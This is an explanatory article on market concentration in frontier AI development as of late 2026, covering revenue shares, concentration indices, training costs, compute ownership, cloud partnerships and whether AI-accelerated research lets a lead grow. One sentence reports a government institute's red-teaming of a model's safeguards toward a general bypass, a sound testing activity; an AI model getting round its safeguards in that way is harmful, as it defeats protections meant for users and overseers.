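# Market concentration in frontier AI development and restrictions on rivals' research access

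## Who builds frontier AI models, and how rivals use one another's products

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Nearly all current ones are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, or labs. As of December 2026, three American companies hold the top places on general tests: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company, also train large models. Several Chinese companies do too, including Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Z.ai (GLM).

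Having so few developers worries people for two connected reasons. The field could narrow further, to one or two companies that would set prices and terms for everybody else. And because these models now help build better models, a developer that turns certain customers away may slow its competitors as well as lose their business. The issue became public in June 2026, when Anthropic limited the use of its model Claude Fable 5 for developing rival frontier models and then withdrew part of the limit.

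### Closed and open-weight models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, so customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner's. Most people use an app or a website. Businesses more often buy API access, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The developer keeps the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training produces) on its own or rented machines and can end anyone's access at any time. A government can also order a developer to cut off access. Dawn reported that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to block non-Americans from its two most powerful models. The company could not screen its users quickly, so it took both models offline for everyone, then later restored them.

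An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once they are released, neither the developer nor a government can recall them. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* recounts that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, asked closed frontier models for help during a cyberattack, but their built-in safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face defended itself with an open-weight GLM model from Z.ai instead.

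Models described as "open" come with different licence terms. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reserves "fully open" for models under a recognised open-source licence and calls the rest "open weight". Alibaba, according to @IT, released a small Qwen model under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the largest one. Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for Kimi K2. Meta, once the most vocal American advocate of open weights, moved to closed models with its Muse series.

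### A product that is also a research tool

Companies buy frontier models largely to write software and analyse data. Building an AI model is largely the same kind of work, since researchers write training code, clean data, run experiments and read the results. A model that can do these tasks for a bank can therefore also do them for a competing lab.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave the example of Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which worked for over a week on a genomics problem with only high-level human direction. Mythos 5 gathered data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a machine-learning model to recognise cells that do the same job in distantly related animals. Anthropic reported that this model outperformed a recent one published in *Science* that was a hundred times larger. A small biology model is very different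 from a frontier language model, but building one involves the same general sort of work. OpenAI rates its models' ability to speed up AI development, and GPT-6.2 Astra is its first public model to reach "High", according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Developers also count on this ability. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the core business plan in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus the company filed in October ahead of a stock-market listing, as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

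A lab's customers include its competitors. Engineers at a rival lab can use Claude or GPT as a coding assistant, as can a start-up that plans to release an open-weight model. Some competitors also train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distil Claude. Academics use the models as assistants and as objects of study, and most could not afford to train anything comparable. Safety researchers need access to the frontier models themselves, because a flaw in Fable 5 may not exist in a weaker model. Before Fable 5 launched, for example, the UK government's AI Security Institute attacked its safeguards and made some progress towards a general method of bypassing them.

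AI labs also depend on their rivals. Google and Amazon, which both build models, are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that extend into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that the cloud firms might favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier refuses or degrades an input that its competitors need. Anthropic's computing suppliers could do this to Anthropic, which could do it to rival labs by withholding Claude.

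### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index ranges from close to zero for a market of many tiny sellers to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring gives the largest firms most of the weight, so in this example the 40 percent firm accounts for more than half of the index and the 10 percent firm for a thirtieth. A market of *n* equal firms has an index of 10,000/*n*, so an index of 3,000 is equivalent to about three and a third equal firms.

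In their 2023 Merger Guidelines, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800 (the 2010 version set the threshold at 2,500). A high index is not illegal by itself, but the agencies presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

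The arithmetic is easy once somebody has decided what the market is, and for frontier AI that decision settles most of the answer.

### Revenue

By revenue, the field looks like a duopoly. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's is less certain. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* put it at roughly $50 billion in September and attributed an earlier $70 billion estimate to investors who had applied Anthropic's method of calculation to OpenAI. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, still gave about $70 billion. Growth since September may account for part of the difference, but the lower figure is better explained.

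If Anthropic and OpenAI were the whole market, revenues of $81 billion and $50 billion would give them shares of 62 and 38 percent and an index of about 5,280. With OpenAI at $70 billion, the index would be about 5,030, close to the two-seller minimum of 5,000. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers also sell models, though Google's and Meta's income from them is part of much larger businesses. Even if all the remaining revenue were split among many small sellers, they would need about $93 billion a year in total to bring the index down to the 1,800 threshold, assuming OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion.

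The market is concentrated, but its ranking is not settled. In 2025, OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of that year. By August 2026 it was $65 billion, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI’s most important number*. The leader changed within months, while the two companies' combined revenue more than tripled.

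### Test scores

The leading developers are closer together in capability. The independent tester Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of coding, factual knowledge, physics reasoning, scientific research tasks and other skills into a single Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's best public model a score of 65. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second as of November 17, at about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. The order changes with the test. InfoCity reported that Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percent on Agents' Last Exam, at a twentieth of the cost.

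Scores are not shares, so squaring them would mean nothing. What can be measured is how long a lead lasts, and the best evidence on that concerns the distance between closed and open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, works it out as follows. He takes the day on which a developer published a model's weights, looks back for the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score, and counts the days between the two releases. He holds one early version of the scoring fixed, because the testers keep revising theirs. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarised his results:

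| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind closed models at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier. This lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's scale, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2.

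Other estimates are longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test data were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, intentionally or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

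A group that can download a strong model may not have the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerator chips for serving it. According to Mozilla figures reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 below, so the gap for a university group with one server is wider than the headline figure.

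### Usage

The three American leaders, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, appear to be losing market share fast, measured by text processed. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models and publishes the totals. Dawn reported that the three companies' combined share on OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June 2026, and that DeepSeek took a clear lead. With 33 percent, the three could add at most 1,089 points to a concentration index, and only if one of them held all of it.

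Use of the top American labs' models was growing even as their share fell. According to Mint's *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, OpenRouter customers used the top American and top Chinese labs' models about equally in May, and in June use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese models tripled. The American share of the two groups' total therefore fell from about half to about 36 percent in a month.

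The other is who uses OpenRouter. It represents developers who want to compare or switch between models and who care about price. It mostly misses companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and it misses people who use a chatbot or see AI answers in a search engine. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology podcast and not a strong source, put OpenRouter's share at 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens. OpenAI alone had more than 900 million weekly users in April, according to 余's *AI產業版圖洗牌？*, and their conversations would not show up on OpenRouter.

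Even these price-conscious developers spend most of their money on closed models, though open models process much of their text. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation count reported by Tom's Hardware. On Vercel, another platform that routes requests, open models handled more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, yet Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the spending, TechCentral.ie reported. That share alone puts the concentration index for spending on Vercel above 4,000. Developers seem to send bulk work to cheap open models and pay for closed ones where quality matters. AI research probably falls in the second group, so OpenRouter's token counts are a poor guide to how easily a rival lab could do without Claude or GPT.

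### The capacity to train the next model

Who will be at the frontier in a year or two depends less on past sales than on the money and computing power available for the next training run. Developers do not report their computing power in any common unit, so their shares cannot be calculated and squared to measure concentration. The closest available measure is their purchase commitments. EconoTimes reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases for Anthropic, nearly all of it for computing and $451.6 billion of it due by the end of 2030. Parekh compared a similar total for Anthropic, $895 billion, with $750 billion for OpenAI. Such totals include contracts that a company might still be able to cancel. TechCentral.ie counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic has firmly committed to pay since late 2025, and nearly twice as much when cancellable and planned contracts are included.

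On this measure the two leaders are close together, and Moonshot, three months behind on test scores, may be much further back. Google belongs near the top, since it owns data centres and rents capacity to Anthropic. But computing power alone does not make a company a frontier developer. Amazon has enough to sell Anthropic at least $110 billion worth over ten years, yet its own open-weight model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the closed frontier.

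## Training costs, computing power and the number of firms at the frontier

A developer pays the cost of training a model up front, and that cost does not depend on how many people use the model. The cost of serving users rises with use, because every answer takes chip time. A firm with many customers can spread the training cost across them, while a newcomer must find the same sum before it has any. Industries with this cost pattern tend to have few sellers, and how few depends on the size of the market as well as the cost of training.

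### A model of entry

Let *S* be the number of identical buyers in a market, each of whom takes *a* − *p* units at a price of *p*, so that *a* is the highest price anyone would pay. A firm pays a fixed cost *F* to enter and then *c* for every unit it sells. All firms sell the same thing. If together they sell *Q* units, the price is *a* − *Q*/*S*, and a firm selling *q* of them earns (*a* − *Q*/*S* − *c*)*q* before its fixed cost. Each firm picks the *q* that earns it most, taking its rivals' sales as given (economists call this Cournot competition). With *n* equal firms, each then sells *S*(*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) units at a price (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1) above unit cost. Multiplying the two and subtracting the fixed cost gives

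profit per firm = *S*(*a* − *c*)²/(*n* + 1)² − *F*

An extra firm hurts the others twice, since it takes some of their customers and also pushes down the price, which is why (*n* + 1) appears squared. Firms keep entering until one more would make a loss. With *a* − *c* = 10, the results are as follows:

| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms that survive | Profit per firm | Price above unit cost |
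| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, a fifth firm would reduce each firm's earnings before fixed cost to 100/36, or about 2.8. This is below the fixed cost of 4, so the fifth firm stays out. If the fixed cost quadruples to 16, two firms would earn only 11.1 each, so only one firm remains. If the market also grows fourfold, all four firms survive again. A higher training cost therefore reduces the number of firms only if it grows faster than the market.

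The model assumes that firms sell identical products, have identical costs, compete on quantity and face a fixed cost that none of them can influence. If they competed on price instead, two firms would be enough to drive the price down to unit cost. Neither would then recover *F*, so only one could last. Claude and GPT are different enough to weaken this kind of price competition.

### Costs that firms raise on purpose

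Treating *F* as fixed is the weakest assumption for AI. John Sutton dropped it in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back by leaving the market. Technology sets some sunk costs, such as the cost of the smallest workable plant, but firms choose how much to spend on advertising or research to make buyers prefer their product. When such a market grows, having the best product becomes more profitable, so the leading firms spend more and the larger market doesn't support more of them. Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found this pattern where firms advertised heavily. Where they advertised little, as with salt and sugar, large markets could be quite fragmented.

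A simple version of the theory makes the number of firms independent of market size. Suppose buyers together spend *S* dollars and choose the product with the most quality per dollar, and suppose that raising quality by 1 percent raises a firm's fixed cost by *γ* percent. With *n* equal firms, each earns *S*/*n*² before fixed cost. A firm that improves its quality by 1 percent raises those earnings by 2(*n* − 1)²/*n* percent. If firms enter until they break even, earnings equal fixed cost, so nobody wants to spend more or less only when the two percentages match:

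2(*n* − 1)²/*n* = *γ*

The number of surviving firms does not depend on the size of the market, *S*. If *γ* is 4.5, four firms survive whether the market is worth $10 billion or $10 trillion. If *γ* is about 2.7, three do, because fewer firms remain when extra quality costs less. All of them break even because they have spent the profits on trying to beat one another. This fits the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration is not by itself a reliable measure of market power, since it can rise when efficient firms win customers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, repeats that caution.

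Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek applied similar reasoning to AI in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could serve it more cheaply than several, and they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), they described fierce competition at the frontier too, but saw economies of scale that could concentrate the market later and worried that it might tip towards one leader. Their argument assumes that better models keep needing more computing power, that one general model can serve many uses, and that customers will pay for the best. Their forecast of competition behind the frontier has held up well, as the cheap open-weight models on OpenRouter show. No monopoly has emerged at the frontier, and the lead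 in revenue has passed from one firm to another.

Anthropic's account of its business is closer to Sutton's theory than to the simple entry model. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company's prospectus describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. A frontier developer therefore has to pay *F* again every few months. It is harder to judge how steeply costs rise with quality. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each step up in capability multiplies the computing power required. That suggests a high *γ*, which makes a big lead expensive and leaves room for several firms.

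### What a frontier model costs

Developers usually keep training figures secret. A rare exception is *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published on December 4, 2026, by Anthropic's chief science officer. It disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications), and many with considerably fewer.

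A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $210 million in chip rental, assuming a rate of $3 per chip-hour. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the run achieves 40 percent of that speed, it takes about 70 million chip-hours. The company's most capable models may have cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the word "most" allows for Mythos and Fable to exceed the threshold.

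Many companies could raise $210 million. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts hundreds of AI start-ups that have raised $100 million or more. Yet it calls developing a cutting-edge model a "multi-billion-dollar proposition" and finds that only five companies have been able to spend that much, and that three of them, including Meta, have not succeeded. Both can be true because the final training run is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research computing the year before, mostly on experiments rather than the final runs of released models. A developer also pays for data, salaries and failed training runs. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

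Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of that on computing and cloud capacity, three times as much as in 2024. This figure includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, so it overstates the fixed cost. Revenue grew twelvefold that year, to nearly $4.6 billion. If the whole market had grown that fast while training costs tripled, there would have been room for more firms under the entry model.

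Since then Anthropic has committed to far larger costs, with purchase commitments due by the end of 2030 averaging more than $100 billion a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. The company is betting that its market will keep growing quickly, and a rival that wants to match its models has to make a similar bet.

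Anthropic roughly breaks even, as firms in the entry model do once no other firm can enter profitably. Financial Express reported that it had operating income of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. By contrast, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. In the model, a firm with such losses would leave the market. OpenAI stays because investors expect a larger market later, so the number of frontier developers currently depends on investors' willingness to fund losses as well as on sales.

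### Who owns the computing power

Computing power for AI is concentrated by country and by company. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. Within the United States, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has said that three companies control two-thirds of cloud computing capacity, in remarks carried by longform.social. Cloud capacity includes ordinary servers of little use for training, so his figure is only a rough guide to who holds AI chips. The leading American cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also build models.

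Anthropic rents most of its computing capacity. Financial Express reported that the company's prospectus describes competing for capacity with much richer companies that own data centres, design their own chips and have long-standing ties to suppliers. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly three times Anthropic's total spending on operations in 2025. Companies that own data centres and companies that rent capacity both depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

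A lead in computing power doesn't produce an equal lead in capability. Chinese developers had a ninth of the American total of computing power and were six to seven months behind, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Second Thoughts judged that Meta's heavy spending had not produced a leading general-purpose model by the spring of 2026. A company seems to need a great deal of computing power to reach the frontier, but among companies that have enough, their ranking seems to depend on skill.

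### Cloud companies as shareholders

Independent labs first got computing power on this scale by selling equity to cloud companies. In a cloud-for-equity partnership, a cloud company invests in a developer, which agrees to buy computing from it. Much of the investment then returns to the cloud company as sales. The cloud company also holds shares that rise in value if the developer succeeds, and it may gain the right to sell the developer's models to its own customers.

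In January 2025 staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion in investment. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained significant equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' computing services. The staff said the deals could harm competition by leaving other developers short of computing power and engineers, making it expensive for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and giving the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

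The Tech Policy Press article *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* argues that the deals tie the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace and create only "the appearance of competition". OpenAI does depend heavily on Microsoft, which received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors. But the competition looks real, since Anthropic's best public model outscores that of Google, an Anthropic shareholder.

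The deals also let new firms reach the frontier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have paid for frontier training out of its early sales, and without the cloud companies' money, the cloud companies might have been the only firms there. Anthropic has become less dependent on any single partner since the FTC study. NDTV Profit reported that it now relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and it also relies on SpaceXAI. Having several partners makes it easier to switch, but all of them except Broadcom, a chip company, are also significant developers of AI models.

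### What keeps entry open

Kaplan credits algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods, with most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. His comparison of OpenAI's models shows that methods can outweigh size. Pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and researchers measure its errors as loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI had put o3 through much more reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. That stage also uses computing power, so the comparison shows that developers can use computing power more or less effectively, not that they can do without it.

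Algorithmic progress helps followers most. It keeps many companies close behind the frontier but does much less to lower the cost of leading. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a $210 million training run would cost $35 million a year later and about $6 million the year after. A company content to be a year behind can therefore enter for far less. The leaders use better methods too, but they spend the savings on stronger models, as Sutton's theory would lead one to expect.

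Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test ideas, most of which fail, so a company with more chips can try more methods. It also determines how many customers a developer can serve and how many AI agents it can put to work on research. Anthropic's efficiency may also be an obstacle to newcomers. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, believes the company trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, though he acknowledges that it cannot see their data. He added that labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that publishing Anthropic's put it at a competitive disadvantage.

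Methods spread between labs anyway. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and DeepSeek published its method for training R1 to reason in January 2025. ChinaTalk calls the benefit of following closely "drafting", after cyclists who ride in a leader's slipstream. Chinese labs copy efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, train on the same kinds of practice tasks, read researchers' blog posts and pick up ideas through social contact. They also use distillation, and may gain from espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that without all this they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven. The estimate depends on guesses about how much each route helps, but even a much smaller effect would matter because the leading American labs are only months apart.

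Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Someone who knows which experiments failed can save a new employer the cost of repeating them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. This movement of people makes it easier to start a lab, but founders still need money for chips, and Anthropic raised part of it from Amazon and Google.

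Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had been falling by between ninefold and 900-fold a year. This helps start-ups that build on rented models, because they can get last year's best performance for very little. But a start-up that trains a model only as good as last year's best has to sell it at that low price. In the entry model, a lower unit cost *c* makes room for more firms, but a price war reduces that number.

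### Falling AI shares and the railway comparison

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Wheeler (2026) warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution) that a bust like those of the American railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

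The history of American railways supports the warning. They crashed in 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s, and most of the period's busts began with a railway depression, according to an interview by Thompson. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went into receivership. The banker J.P. Morgan reorganised several of them and, according to the financial policy consultancy FedFin, brokered a truce between warring owners that served his own interests. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track. Like AI, railways required a huge outlay before the first sale but had a low cost for each extra customer. Once a company had built its line, it would carry freight at almost any price above running costs, and the resulting rate wars ruined companies until the owners combined.

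Railway assets last much longer than AI assets. Track and rights of way last for decades, so a bankrupt line kept running and pushing prices down, and whoever bought it owned the only route between some towns. A frontier model loses most of its lead within months, and its chips become outdated in a few years. A developer that runs out of money can keep selling its existing model for a while, but it falls behind once it cannot pay for the next one. In the entry model, if the market shrinks by 36 percent, from *S* = 1 to 0.64, while *F* stays at 4, the number of firms falls from four to three. This fall would come sooner in AI than in railways because AI firms must pay *F* again sooner. A buyer of a failed AI developer would gain staff, chips and customers, but no permanent equivalent of a railway's exclusive route, and it could not withdraw open-weight models.

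A bust would also make entry cheaper, because bankrupt companies sell their chips and lay off engineers. That would help a newcomer only if someone were still willing to finance it.

The leading developers can still raise money. Anthropic had $131 billion before it listed its shares, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus. It raised $81.3 billion more in the largest stock-market listing in history, two weeks after the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent in a day, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI is more exposed, since it lost more in 2025 and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signalled by September that it would not go ahead with a listing, the Los Angeles Times reported. The large cloud companies are the safest. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a report critical of the industry, argues that they are rich enough to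 absorb short-term losses and that they profit from AI developers' need for computing whichever developer wins.

If money stays tight, smaller labs that depend on new investment are the most likely to disappear, and cloud companies are the most likely to buy them. OpenAI would be next at risk, especially if its losses have continued. Mergers among the smaller labs would barely change a revenue index that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate, but they would remove the companies most likely to join the frontier later. Regulation also shaped how the railway consolidation ended. In 1904 the Supreme Court broke up Northern Securities, a holding company that Morgan and his allies had used to combine competing lines in the north-west.

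## AI that speeds up AI research, and whether a lead can grow

One lab could also end up alone at the frontier even if no rival runs out of money. If its models speed up its research, it gets a better model sooner, and that model speeds up the research again. Automated AI research means any use of AI to build better AI, from an assistant that fixes a researcher's code to a system that plans and runs experiments by itself. A lead can grow this way only if the feedback is strong and rivals cannot get the same help.

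### The feedback loop

AI research is mostly trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change to the way a model learns, writes the code, trains a small model to test it and reads the results. A lab's progress depends on how quickly it can run these tests. A model that writes the code and checks the results lets the same staff run more of them. The lab then finds enough improvements for its next model sooner, and that model is a better research assistant.

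The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research is slowed because researchers find the easy improvements early, so later ones take more work. It is also slowed because every test needs chips, no matter how quickly its code is written.

Economists capture the growing difficulty in an equation:

*g* = *k* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the quality of the lab's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computing power, and *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is usually below one because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort raises *g* by about 50 percent. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With β = 0.5, *g* falls by about 30 percent each time *A* doubles, if effort stays the same.

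A lab that relies on people has to keep hiring to keep its software improving at a steady rate. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips do more of it, so research labor *L* rises in proportion to software quality *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so it speeds up only if λ exceeds β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a ratio of 1.2, each doubling of software quality takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4 and the same β, the ratio is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer.

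Published estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of one. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep unusually complete records of their tests, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Estimates for some other kinds of software are above one, with wide margins of error. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). Labs don't publish the records of research effort that would narrow the range.

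Scarce chips could stop the loop even if the ratio is well above one. If experiments take up half of all research time and AI cannot shorten them, making the other half twelve times faster raises the overall pace only 1.8 times, and no assistant could more than double it. The counter-argument is that a better researcher picks better experiments and so needs fewer. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested this on data from four labs in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Research labour could substitute for chips in one version, but not in the one that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. If chips are the limit, the labs that own the most of them will lead, and buying a rival's model will help the others much less.

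### Two labs

The same equation applies to two competing labs. Suppose they have equal numbers of chips, λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the leader's software is twice as good as the follower's. If each lab uses only its own model, the follower's software improves about 7 percent more slowly than the leader's. The gap in quality widens, but the follower stays a fixed number of months behind because it follows the same path of improvement. If the follower can instead use the leader's model as freely as the leader does, the two labs have the same research effort, but the follower has easier improvements left to find. Its software then improves about 40 percent faster than the leader's, and it catches up.

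AI that speeds up AI research does not by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. The leader also needs something the follower won't have when it reaches the same point, such as more chips or well-kept secrets. If the leader refuses to sell its model, that mainly stops the follower from closing the gap.

In an illustrative example with fixed speed-ups, lab A leads lab B by 3 months, and its own model speeds up its research by 50 percent. In a year, lab A makes 18 months of progress at the old pace. If lab B gets no speed-up, it makes 12 months of progress, and the lead grows to 3 + 18 − 12 = 9 months. If lab B can buy access to a model that speeds up its research by 30 percent, it makes 15.6 months of progress, and the lead grows to 5.4 months. Access therefore gives lab B an extra 3.6 months of progress in a single year.

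| Lab B's speed-up during the year | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Calendar months since lab A was at lab B's level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 percent, bought from lab A | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 50 percent, bought from lab A | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 50 percent from its own model, starting in month 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The last row is probably closest to how frontier labs compete. After three months lab B reaches lab A's starting point, and a model of that quality ought to help it as much as it helped lab A. If lab B could also buy the 30 percent speed-up for the first few months, lab A's lead after a year would shrink by only one month, from about 4.5 months to 3.5. OpenAI and Google, which have strong models of their own, are in roughly this position with Claude. A start-up that cannot train a comparable model is closer to the first row, unless another lab will sell to it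 or an open-weight model is good enough.

### Measuring the help that AI gives

Nobody can observe how fast a lab would have moved without AI. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the speed-up by timing developers on tasks with and without AI. By February 2026 this method no longer worked well. METR (2026) reported that more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small.

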